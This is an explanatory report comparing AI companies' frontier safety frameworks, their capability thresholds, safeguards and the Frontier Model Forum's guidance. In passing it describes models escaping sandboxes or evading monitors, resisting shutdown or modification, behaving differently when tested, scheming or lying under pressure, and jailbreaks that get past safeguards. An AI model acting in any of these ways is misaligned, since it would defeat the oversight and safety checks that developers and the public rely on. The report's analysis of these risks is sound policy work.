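Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets Critical Capability Thresholds, without grades, in three areas: CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. If tests before deployment show that a model has reached a threshold, Amazon will not deploy it publicly without appropriate safeguards. Amazon told the OECD that it tests for a model's maximum capability, which is the right measure to compare with a capability threshold.

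The rule is easy to follow, but it covers only public deployment. METR found no condition in Amazon's framework for halting development, although Amazon had promised in Seoul that in extreme cases it would neither develop nor deploy a model.

### Benchmark scores at xAI and Magic

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks that yields a score. METR noted that xAI and Magic relied heavily on benchmark scores, while most companies relied on description and judgement. In its February 2025 draft, xAI planned to use benchmarks to test its Grok models for knowledge that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction, and to measure how well the models resisted requests for that help.

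An advantage of this approach is that anyone can rerun a public benchmark to see whether a model has crossed the line, which makes it the kind of threshold the Seoul commitments called for. But a written test is only indirect evidence of what a person could do in a laboratory with the model's help, and the result depends on the testers' skill.

A numerical threshold also has little value unless crossing it leads to action. When xAI replaced its draft with a finished framework in 2025, it kept quantitative thresholds, but the Future of Life Institute found that the company covered a narrow range of risks and did not specify which safeguards a breach would trigger.

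Magic's AGI Readiness Policy covered cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that copy and sustain themselves, and potentially biological weapons. Magic called its dangerous capability levels illustrative and promised to develop detailed tests for them before deploying frontier coding models. It therefore published its thresholds before it had the tests to apply them, much as Google had in the first version of its framework.

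### NVIDIA, Cohere, G42 and Naver

According to METR, NVIDIA sorted models into risk categories by their capabilities, intended use and level of autonomy. Models with the same ability could therefore get different ratings. For example, a model that is good at biology might rate lower as a supervised aid to drug researchers than as an agent that plans and runs its own experiments. Ordinary product safety works this way, and the Seoul commitments allow it. Relying on intended use is a weakness, however, because someone who steals or downloads a model may use it for something else. NVIDIA's list of dangers was also broader than most, and included large-scale unlawful discrimination as well as cyberattacks and CBRN weapons.

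Cohere, which sells models to businesses, moved furthest from the usual subjects and wrote its framework about risks to its customers. Under malicious use it lists malware and child sexual exploitation, and under harmful outputs it lists illegal discrimination and insecure computer code. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, had hinted at this focus in his statement in Seoul, where he named disinformation, data security and bias among the most pressing concerns and wanted to give priority to the risks most likely to cause problems. That priority is defensible for a company whose models are not the most capable in the world, but it does not fit easily with a promise to publish a framework "focused on severe risks".

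G42's framework covered two risks, biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. A model would reach the biological threshold if it enabled someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a weapon, or made it easier to design new weapons with much greater potential for damage. G42 also planned to work on biological design tools, the specialised models that scientists use to design molecules, and acknowledged that there was less research on how to test them.

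Naver's framework covered loss of control and misuse, with biochemical weapons as an example of misuse. METR found a condition for halting deployment in the framework, but no capability thresholds and no measures to protect model weights. The companies had named robust security for unreleased weights as one of the safeguards in Seoul.

### Shared requirements or shared documents

The case for shared requirements is strongest in biology. G42 set its threshold at help for someone with introductory experience. Microsoft's high grade refers to people with a scientific education, and Magic's threshold refers to a "non-expert" who could make a viable pandemic agent. Anthropic's October 2024 revision referred to people with a basic background in science or engineering, and OpenAI's beta framework had referred to people with the training of an introductory undergraduate course. The companies' standards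 for success vary, and Magic's is the most demanding. Even so, five companies had independently published thresholds that referred to much the same kind of person, so they agreed on more than the need to cover biological weapons.

That similarity more likely came from later companies reading the three existing frameworks, which had already set their biology thresholds around helping people with little training, than from the Seoul commitments, which contain no threshold for biology or any other risk. The commitments more plausibly explain why later companies wrote frameworks at all. Nine of the twelve appeared after May 2024, several of them close to the deadline, and Meta opened its framework by referring to its Seoul promise.

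The frameworks fall short of the Seoul commitments in important ways. Companies had promised checkable thresholds, but *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

These gaps would have led the companies to handle the same model differently. Microsoft would rate Alder high-risk and have to reduce the risk before deploying it. Meta would probably keep it in-house. Nothing in METR's summary of Cohere's framework would require the company to hold Alder back, because the listed dangers do not include biological weapons and METR found no halt condition of either kind.

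All twenty signatories agreed that, in extreme cases, they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not contain. In December 2025, METR counted six signatories whose frameworks included conditions for halting both development and deployment: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

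## 2025: revised frameworks and the first models treated as crossing a threshold

In April 2025, OpenAI believed that none of its models could pose a severe risk in biology or hacking, even without safeguards. The models' limited capabilities had made them safe to release, but the company expected that it would soon have to rely on safeguards instead.

OpenAI set out this view in version 2 of its framework, dated 15 April. Anthropic revised its policy on 31 March and again on 14 May, xAI replaced its draft on 20 August, and Google DeepMind issued version 3.0 of its framework on 22 September. By late July, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a model that they treated as having reached their threshold for biological risk, although neither company was sure that its model had.

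### Two levels and a new way to judge safeguards

OpenAI dropped its low and medium grades, which had not affected its decisions, and kept High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, while a Critical model creates an unprecedented kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can carry out a whole attack on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit useful vulnerabilities automatically. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and execute new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal.

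When a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against the model itself before its staff use it on a large scale. A model that is good at hacking and can act alone for long periods might escape the closed environment in which it runs or evade the software that monitors it. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track every other risk.

The company also changed how it judges safeguards. The beta required it to repeat the capability tests with the safeguards switched on, an approach it now considers flawed. A model might refuse every question in a fixed test and still answer an attacker who phrased the question differently. Under version 2, staff list the ways a release could lead to severe harm and choose a safeguard for each. They also decide how to measure whether each safeguard works and what result would be good enough. The results go to the Safety Advisory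 Group in a Safeguards Report.

This is a better way to study safeguards, but outsiders will find it harder to check because OpenAI now sets the target for each safeguard itself, whereas the beta had one rule for every release. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing high-risk models, having previously ruled out anything above medium. The old limit applied to the grade after safeguards, so the change is smaller than this suggests.

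Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy overall to see an update but criticised version 2 of OpenAI's framework for no longer requiring the safety tests of fine-tuned models that the beta had included. In version 2, OpenAI says testing should match the access it expects attackers to have, for example by fine-tuning a model if it will release the weights. Tests of a model whose weights it doesn't plan to release may therefore understate what someone could do after stealing them, so OpenAI has to rely on its security to cover that risk.

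Anthropic had already made a similar move from fixed tests to arguments. Since version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in October 2024, Anthropic has no longer named its tests in advance, and instead has to argue that a model is far enough below each capability threshold. The policy sets the safeguards required at each threshold. "ASL-3" now refers only to a set of safeguards, whereas before version 2.0 it also described a class of models.

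Version 2.1 added a second threshold for CBRN weapons, CBRN-4, which Anthropic defines as enough help for a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed weapons programme. It also dropped the rule that Anthropic must define the tests for the next safety level by the time a model reached the current one. Anthropic considered the rule needlessly complex because capability thresholds do not naturally fall into levels. It promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. Anthropic could therefore build a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards before deciding what ASL-4 safeguards would involve, and version 2.2 still leaves those to a future update.

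Anthropic also split its threshold for automated AI research in two. A model reaches the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. It reaches the higher one, AI R&D-5, if AI development speeds up enough to fit two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year in that period, so the threshold is roughly a 1,000-fold increase in a year (35 × 35).

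OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement has a similar indicator, but it requires a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. An AI system that doubled the pace of progress would cross Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's indicator. The companies also measure progress differently. OpenAI would still call a model Critical if it amounted to a superhuman research scientist, whatever the pace of progress.

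### Persuasion, shutdown and loss of control

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April. It argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed a response from society as a whole. It said it would instead address persuasion by banning the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, setting rules for how its models behave, and investigating influence operations.

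Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, told Goldman and Kahn that the change was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics, said that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children or to people living under authoritarian governments. An anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought the decision was reasonable, saying persuasion was hard to test before release and less clearly harmful than help with a weapon.

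Monitoring after release makes sense for harm that builds up over many conversations, since the company has time to notice a campaign and close the accounts behind it. It offers no protection if someone steals the model and runs it elsewhere. Anthropic also left persuasion out of its commitments in version 2.2, saying that nobody yet understood the capability well enough.

Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later, adding a critical level for "harmful manipulation" in version 3.0 of its framework. In the wording that METR reproduces, a model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. Google called the level exploratory, partly conceding the point about measurement.

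Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) focused on another addition, the risk that a model might try to stop people from shutting it down or modifying it. Google proposed two illustrative levels. At the first, a model understands its situation and can avoid basic oversight well enough that Google could not rule out the model seriously undermining human control. At the second, Google could not rule this out even while monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning. But Google set no criteria for when this risk would be acceptable, so a model could reach either level without triggering a fixed rule about its release.

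OpenAI also declined to set thresholds for such behaviour, but if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category and OpenAI finds that the model can undermine its safeguards, the company must show that the safeguards would still work. Once a model reaches AI R&D-4, Anthropic must identify the most pressing risks from models with goals of their own and explain how it has reduced them. By September, all three companies covered models that escape control, but each had different triggers for a response.

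Google strengthened its safety reviews. Before it releases a model that has reached a critical level for misuse, staff must review a safety case, a structured argument that the risk has been reduced to an appropriate level. Models that speed up AI research also need this review before large-scale use inside Google. Version 3.0 is less definite about security. Google recommends a security level for each capability, but may accept a lower one if it matches what other companies give similar models, or if Google judges that the benefits of releasing the model's weights outweigh the risks. Google published version 3.1 in April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

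### xAI's two numbers

xAI's draft of February 2025 applied only to models that the company had not begun to develop, and promised an update within three months. The update took six. In August, xAI (2025) set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. It must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must be dishonest in fewer than half the cases on a benchmark called MASK, which compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

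The first number is a limit on how often dangerous answers get past the safeguards. Few frameworks set a numerical limit on this remaining risk. But xAI developed the questions internally with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, so outsiders cannot rerun the test as they could with a public benchmark. The limit also allows more risk than it appears to, because attackers try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 20 chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. Real attempts are not independent, so this figure is only an illustration.

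The filters behind this number are based on a threat model with five critical steps: planning an attack, getting around controls on supplies, obtaining the materials, understanding the theory, and applying the laboratory methods. xAI blocks detailed help with each step. It was still working on a similar list for attacks on critical infrastructure. Its safeguards included classifiers for questions about cyberterrorism, but to prevent cyberattacks, it said it relied for now on its basic policy of refusing clearly criminal requests. Outside assessors had found the models less capable than a human professional at realistic hacking tasks.

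The honesty limit is much harder to defend, since a model that lied under pressure in 49 of 100 cases would pass. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", and the version posted on LessWrong added that xAI had not said whether its model met the other limit. xAI acknowledged that sound tests in this area are hard to build, since a model may behave differently if it recognises a test, and planned to add thresholds based on other benchmarks. It also treated Grok's public replies on X as a form of monitoring, which can reveal flattery or falsehoods but is unlikely to catch a model that is hiding something.

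By 31 December, xAI (2025) had reissued the document as its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, and a further version followed in June 2026.

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

The most disputed clause in version 2 of OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its own safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, responded that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the clause showed that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions and that none of its promises were "carved in stone". The objection is that a safety rule matters most when a company is under pressure to drop it, and a careless rival creates that pressure. If every company may relax its rules once one has done so, the least careful company can set the standard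 for all of them.

Goldman and Kahn quoted the clause without the limits attached to it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists them in the same paragraph:

- OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that a rival's release has changed the situation.
- It must judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must say publicly that it is making the change.
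- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of every 100 attempts to get dangerous help, and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops only 50. The last condition would let OpenAI weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 51. The condition on overall risk might not prevent this, because anyone OpenAI blocked could turn to the rival, so weaker safeguards at OpenAI would add little to the total. A third company with the same clause could reason the same way. OpenAI would still have to admit the change publicly, which may be the most useful of the four conditions because it gives critics and governments a chance to object.

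Under Version 2, rivals can also affect ordinary releases. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards for such a release are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known about other companies' safeguards. OpenAI does not attach the four conditions to that judgement.

Anthropic had a similar clause in a footnote to version 2.2. It might lower its required safeguards if another company had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own systems, and make a significant effort to persuade the American government to regulate. It did not promise to remain more protective than the other company. Version 3.0 of Google's framework treats other companies' models as an ordinary consideration.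 If a similarly capable public model has few safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk, and the framework does not require it to disclose that it relied on this reasoning.

OpenAI therefore drew most of the criticism, even though its clause had the most conditions. Google gave the clearest reason for having such a clause, which is that some safeguards benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them. This is true of safeguards on models that help with known weapons, since an attacker needs only one unprotected model. It is also a reason for companies to agree on minimum safeguards, but none of these clauses establishes any.

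### One model under six frameworks

The companies' levels for biological weapons are easier to compare when applied to a single case. Suppose that Alder, the imagined model from earlier, significantly helps a person with a basic science degree to make a known biological weapon, but does not help experts design a new one. Suppose also that all six companies agree the help is significant, so any differences come from the wording. The table applies the framework versions in force in autumn 2025. It uses the texts METR reproduces for Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and takes the baselines for Microsoft and Meta from the Forum's 2025 survey.

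| Framework | Level reached | Baseline | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | CBRN-3 | Online resources of 2023 | ASL-3 protection against misuse and theft, or interim measures that give the same assurance |
| OpenAI, version 2 | High | Tools available in 2021 | High-standard security, and safeguards against misuse before external release |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | CBRN uplift level 1, if severe harm is a likely result | No generative AI | A reviewed safety case before external release, and security at the recommended level or otherwise judged adequate |
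| Microsoft, 2025 | High | Currently available tools, including open-weight models | Risk reduced to medium or low before deployment |
| Meta, first version | Probably High | Existing tools, including other frontier models | No release, and access limited to a core research team |
| Amazon, 2025 | Critical threshold, but only if the person could "reliably" produce and deploy the weapon | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | No public deployment without appropriate safeguards |

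Five of the six would probably put Alder at a level that requires action before release. Amazon's threshold is the hardest to meet because it requires someone to produce and deploy an actual weapon. In the trial described earlier, 30 of 100 novices succeeded with Alder's help, a large improvement but hardly reliable production, and they were only completing a harmless laboratory procedure.

Google describes the person by resources (low to medium) rather than education or technical background, so a novice with a lot of money might fall outside its definition. Anthropic's comparison assumes the novice has funding and up to a year to work on the weapon.

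If Alder also significantly lowered the barriers for people with little skill, Microsoft would have to move it from high to critical, but OpenAI would leave it at High. OpenAI's Critical level in biology requires a model that can either help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or complete the production of a weapon without human intervention.

Google's baseline excludes generative AI altogether, so a better chatbot from another company does not make Alder look safer. The fixed years that Anthropic and OpenAI use have the same effect. Amazon's phrase "existing tools" leaves it unclear whether a rival's model counts. A fixed baseline may apply to only part of the process. Anthropic uses 2023 to decide whether a model has reached CBRN-3, but its test of whether the ASL-3 safeguards work compares the help attackers can extract with "other available tools", with no date given.

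The consequences for training also differ. At CBRN-3, Anthropic may not train a model at least as capable as Alder until its ASL-3 security is in place. OpenAI requires security controls during development but requires a halt only for Critical models.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic's policy required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic expected that there might be a substantial period in which it could not rule out the risk but also could not show that models were close to the threshold.

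The rule first applied on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had ruled out CBRN-3 for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4, though it had not concluded that the model had reached that threshold. One piece of evidence was a small trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's system card, plans written with Opus 4 without its safeguards scored about two and a half times as high as plans written with only the internet. The trial measured planning on paper, so it did not show how many of these people would have succeeded in a laboratory.

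Anthropic put both parts of the ASL-3 standard in place. To prevent misuse, it ran classifiers that check conversations in real time and block dangerous help with CBRN weapons. The classifiers were part of a design it had outlined in October 2024, which also included access controls, slower and more detailed monitoring, and rapid fixes for newly discovered ways around the safeguards. To prevent theft of the model weights, it limited how much data could leave the systems holding them, so that copying them would take longer and be easier to notice. Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-4 safeguards and released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under the weaker ASL-2 standard.

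Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard that Opus 4 would have to meet, in version 2.2. The standard had previously required protection against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. It now excluded all insiders compromised by a state, and any sophisticated insider, meaning someone who has or can request access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic argued that the danger at CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, and that this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on almost any question, than from theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights.

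The argument about likelihood is reasonable, but one employee who published the weights would permanently give everyone an unprotected model, while Anthropic can fix a jailbreak. The timing also suggests that Anthropic may have changed the standard because it could not meet the old one, though the validity of its stated reasons does not depend on the timing.

OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. Earlier that year, in a passage METR quotes, OpenAI had described versions of its deep research system without safeguards as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Its biology tests then covered five stages from idea to release, including how to fix failed laboratory procedures. OpenAI had no definitive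 evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe harm, and said it was acting as a precaution.

The safeguards were also much like Anthropic's. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier flagged conversations about biological topics, and a reasoning model then examined them. OpenAI could suspend users who sought dangerous help, and it offered rewards to people who found ways around the protections.

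Within two months, two companies with differently built frameworks had responded to much the same uncertainty in much the same way. This is stronger evidence of convergence than a shared phrase about novices. But Anthropic's rule required it to act once it could not rule out the danger, whereas OpenAI had more freedom to decide. Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and may conclude that a model is below High if the automated tests do not reach their warning levels. Each company also made the decision about its own model, based largely on its own tests. Because both had safeguards ready at launch, neither had to choose between obeying its halt condition and releasing its model.

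## November 2024 to February 2026: the Forum's guidance on writing and applying a framework

Between November 2024 and February 2026, the Forum issued eight documents on how to write and apply a framework. Three are short briefs on the components of a framework, thresholds in general, and thresholds for biological weapons. Five are technical reports on capability assessments, the choice of risks, safeguards, outside assessors, and cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists their dates. This guidance is separate from the members' exchange of information about threats and from their ratings of jailbreaks.

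How much the documents could make companies' frameworks more alike depends largely on how strongly they are worded. In some passages the Forum recommends a practice, usually with "should". More often it describes what developers "typically" or "may" do, and in a few places it notes that its members differ.

### What a framework should contain

The Frontier Model Forum's first brief, published in November 2024, has the most recommendations. It set out what the Forum called "a preliminary consensus among member firms". At the time, only three of the six members had a published framework. The Forum said a framework should identify risks from CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, define clear thresholds and give reasons for them. The framework should also explain how and how often the company will assess its models, describe the safeguards planned for each threshold, and set out a process for updates.

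Some of the wording is softer. Companies "should also consider" committing to publish information about their assessments. A framework "may" list the measures that make the company's staff comply with it, and should specify internal and external oversight "as appropriate".

The Forum believed that all existing frameworks already contained a halt condition: if a model passes a threshold before effective safeguards exist, companies "commit to taking appropriate action such as restricting further development and public deployment". A table in the brief shortens this to pausing development or public deployment. In Seoul, the companies had promised that in extreme cases they would neither develop nor deploy a model. A company that held back only its public release would arguably meet the brief's condition but not the Seoul promise.

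### How a risk earns a place

In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum described how members choose the risks in their frameworks. Staff start with preliminary research and conversations with experts, looking for risks with the four features described earlier. They then study the most likely candidates in depth and produce threat scenarios, which specify what an attacker would have to do, which of the model's capabilities would help, and what other tools the attacker would need. Testers and safeguard designers work from these scenarios. Some developers also look for dangers that nobody has listed yet, by studying how people use released models or consulting specialists in other fields.

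The Forum presented this as a survey of practice, and the four features leave a lot to judgement. For example, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework two months before the report, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own three months after it. Both companies could use the Forum's list to defend their choice, because each decides for itself whether the path to severe harm is credible and whether ordinary monitoring would catch the harm in time.

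Members agree more on the traditional dangers. All six had a threshold for biological weapons in May 2025, and all six named advanced cyber threats as a key risk by February 2026, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) is the first report in the series about a single danger. It starts from this agreement and addresses the harder problems of setting and evaluating cyber thresholds and deciding which safeguards are sufficient.

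### How to define a threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025, compares four kinds of threshold:

- A compute threshold limits the computing power used in training. It is easy to measure, but better methods can produce a dangerous model with less computing power, and a large model may be harmless. The Forum considered it useful "at best" as a first filter.
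- A risk threshold limits the probability and size of a harm, as aviation regulators do when they set an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It has the closest link to what society cares about, but it is hard to estimate for AI.
- A capability threshold is easier to measure than risk, though it may miss how people will use the model after release.
- An outcome-based threshold, such as Meta's, starts from an intolerable result.

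The Forum observed that capability thresholds were the most common type and called them "an effective compromise", but did not tell members to use them. In its June report, it added that developers deciding whether their safeguards are good enough also consider how well society could withstand an attack.

The June report notes that the six members use different baselines. It suggests, as one option, that developers could commit to safety standards at least as strict as the current level across the industry, and share enough information for others to know what that level is. If every developer joined, none could lower the level. But a developer outside the arrangement could release a poorly protected model, and the others might then treat that model's protections as the new level.

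The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes the nearest thing to a common threshold. A model crosses it if, compared with other available resources, it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. The Forum found "slight variations" on this threshold in all six members' frameworks and concluded that the industry was approaching a consensus.

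It also described what the consensus leaves open. Developers must still judge how much help is "significant", without an agreed baseline. Only some thresholds require the model's help to lead to reliable or consistent results in practice. There is "full consensus" only on the importance of measuring how much a model helps people with little skill. These gaps account for most of the differences between the six companies in the comparison above.

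The Forum also said the threshold "should primarily be used" to decide on further assessments or safeguards, because an attacker who has the information may still lack access to a laboratory or dangerous materials. A company could fully accept the threshold and still disagree with other companies about when to halt.

### How to design an evaluation

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three methods for finding out whether a model has reached a threshold. A developer would often start with the method that takes the fewest resources and move to a more demanding one only if the result leaves doubt, although in practice the methods may overlap.

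A relative capability assessment, the least demanding kind, compares a new model with one the developer has already assessed. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than an older model judged safe without safeguards, the developer can infer that the new one is safe too. If it performs about as well as a model that needed safeguards, the same safeguards may be enough. The assessment takes only days because most of the tests are automated. The inference is less reliable near a threshold, where a small gain in score could mean an important gain in ability. The old benchmarks may also fail to detect a new skill, such as operating a computer.

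A bottleneck assessment tests a model for the ability that experts believe attackers lack. The laboratory problems that testers set for Alder, the imagined model, were an assessment of this type. To decide what score matters, developers may compare a novice using the model with someone who has a relevant doctorate. If the novice does much worse on the key tasks, the obstacle probably remains. The assessment takes from a few days to a couple of weeks for a model near a threshold. It can mislead if the experts chose the wrong obstacle. An attacker might also combine two models, one good at ideas and the other at practical details, neither of which would raise concern when tested alone.

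In a threat simulation assessment, people carry out a large part of an attack in a harmless form, some with the model and some without. Alder's trial was one of these, with 100 novices in each group. With only ten people in each group, the trial might have produced three successes against one, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Simulations also tend to overstate the danger, because the organisers give participants a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, all of which a real attacker would have to find. Simulations are so expensive that the Forum suggested running them periodically to measure the danger from AI models in general, and applying the results to comparable models.

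Researchers have begun to turn such results into estimates of risk by combining them with the number of potential attackers and their chances of success. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 people a year would attempt an attack at Alder's level of difficulty, and that 1 in 500 of those who completed the laboratory work would go on to carry it out. Alder's 20-point uplift would then add 50 × 0.2 × 1/500 = 0.02 attacks a year, or one every fifty years. With 500 would-be attackers a year, it would add one every five years. The trial result is the same in both cases, so the estimate depends mostly on the number of attackers, which nobody knows. The Forum acknowledged that there is no established method for making these estimates.

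For elicitation, the Forum listed "common good practices":

- test a version of the model with its refusals reduced;
- match the effort to what a realistic attacker could manage;
- leave a margin for better techniques that people may discover after release, or treat the result as valid for a limited time.

The biosafety brief adds that developers should base a decision on several evaluations together. Its list of warning signs includes help with acquiring materials, troubleshooting protocols and releasing a weapon. But the Forum could not specify which combination of results would show that a model had crossed the threshold.

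The report on assessments is mostly descriptive, and the Forum called it a "field-wide perspective" that does not represent any single company's methods. This makes it hard to tell which member does what. For example, the report says that most developers keep the people who test models separate from those who build them, and that "some" have additional reviewers check the methods, but the passage does not name any of these developers.

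Companies also differ in how they report results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Each report contained useful details that the other two lacked. The three reports date from spring 2025, too early for the Forum's April guidance to have had much effect.

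### How to test safeguards

In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum sorted safeguards into five groups and acknowledged their limits. Developers can filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data, but much of it is also useful for vaccines, and a model may infer the missing parts from harmless material. They can train a model to refuse, but someone who can retrain it may undo that training with a few dozen harmful examples. They can use classifiers to block dangerous requests, but classifiers that catch more of these tend to block more innocent requests too. Access controls can limit who uses a model and what the model can do on a computer. Developers can also help others defend themselves, for example by supporting better screening of synthetic DNA orders.

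Developers test safeguards individually and in combination. Individual tests help to locate faults, but only a combined test can show how much protection the whole system provides. Suppose Alder's refusal training stops 90 per cent of dangerous requests and its classifier also stops 90 per cent. If the two fail independently, 1 per cent of dangerous requests get through. If the phrasings that get past one always get past the other, 10 per cent get through, the same as with refusal training alone.

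A company's own staff know the system best but may miss the same weaknesses as the people who built it, so developers also use specialist firms and academic researchers, and offer rewards to anyone who finds a weakness. Many give testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have, for example by allowing more requests per hour, so that the system faces a harder test than it would in real use.

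The Forum wrote that companies had "begun to explore" writing up the results as a structured argument. Anthropic did so for Claude 4, explaining why it considered the remaining risk low enough and what had to stay in place to keep it low. The Forum called it "important" for developers to verify that safeguards reduce risk to an acceptable level under realistic conditions, but it proposed no common pass mark.

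### When to bring in an outsider

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three possible roles for outside assessors. One is confirmation, which means checking the developer's own work. Assessors might rerun a test whose result was close to a threshold, review whether a biology test measures dangerous ability or only general knowledge, or examine the reasoning that led from the results to the decision to release. A rerun can reveal scoring mistakes or a model's sensitivity to small changes in wording. A review of the reasoning can show that a company treated a lack of evidence for danger as evidence of safety, but it can't show how the safeguards behave under attack.

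Assessors can also test robustness, using methods they choose themselves. The Forum mentioned METR's tests of autonomous AI research and Apollo Research's work on detecting models that scheme against their developers. A conclusion is more credible if two groups reach it by different methods. The third job is to supply expertise or staff the company lacks. In biosecurity, for instance, the outsider helps build a test rather than judging someone else's.

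The Forum considered outside work "particularly valuable" when a model was near or past a threshold, or when a safeguard was new. For a model far from any threshold, it thought a limited check might be enough. But the developer decides when and how deeply to involve an outsider, and it uses its own tests to determine whether the model is near a threshold. If those tests understate the model's abilities, the developer may not see a need for the outsider who could have found the error.

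The report also uses the word "third-party" loosely. For open-ended robustness tests, it allows company employees who are "sufficiently independent" of the teams that ran the original tests, though they still depend on the company for their jobs. The Forum recommended giving outside assessors only "the minimum information necessary". This protects trade secrets and dangerous material, but a developer that interprets it strictly could prevent an assessor from finding much.

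The Forum acknowledged that its members "often differ" in what they want from outside assessments and how they arrange them, and that assessors differ too. The report describes practices "rather than prescribed standards", partly because no such standards existed. The Forum left questions about funding and sharing findings for later work.

### Whether members changed their frameworks

Three recommendations from these documents are specific enough to test against the members' frameworks.

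The first is the use of capability thresholds, which the Forum called current best practice in November 2024. METR had already found them in every policy it studied that August. The Forum also gave twofold, fourfold and sixfold increases in a model's capabilities as examples of when to repeat an assessment. Anthropic's first framework had earlier used a fourfold increase in effective compute, and Google's had used a sixfold one.

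Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their first frameworks after the brief. Amazon and Microsoft used capability thresholds, but they could have taken the idea from earlier frameworks rather than the brief. Meta started from outcomes instead. The Forum published its brief on thresholds four days after Meta's framework appeared, citing Meta and describing outcome-based thresholds as another promising compromise.

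The threshold for biological weapons is a better test, because Google and Meta later rewrote theirs. The Forum's May 2025 appendix quotes Google's threshold as significant help to a "low-resourced actor", with no baseline for comparison. Version 3.0 of Google's framework, published four months later, added a baseline that excluded generative AI. This brought Google closer to the guidance, since the Forum had called some baseline necessary. But Google still described the attacker by resources, while the Forum's wording refers to scientific expertise. Anthropic and OpenAI had little to change, because their thresholds already fitted the consensus when the Forum wrote it down.

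Meta's second version changed more. Its new test, "substantially contribute", is closer than the old one to the "significant" help in the Forum's threshold. The new version also added loss of control, after the Forum had included autonomous behaviour among the areas of emerging consensus. These two changes are probably the best candidates for the Forum's influence, but there are other possible explanations. Critics had objected to Meta's high threshold, other members already covered loss of control, and companies were preparing for new laws.

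The recommendation that companies commit to a pause seems to have had the least effect. Amazon's framework, published after the brief, restricts only public deployment, which the brief's wording allowed. Anthropic's commitment had been stronger, but the recommendation did not prevent the company from attaching several conditions to its pause by version 3.4 of its framework.

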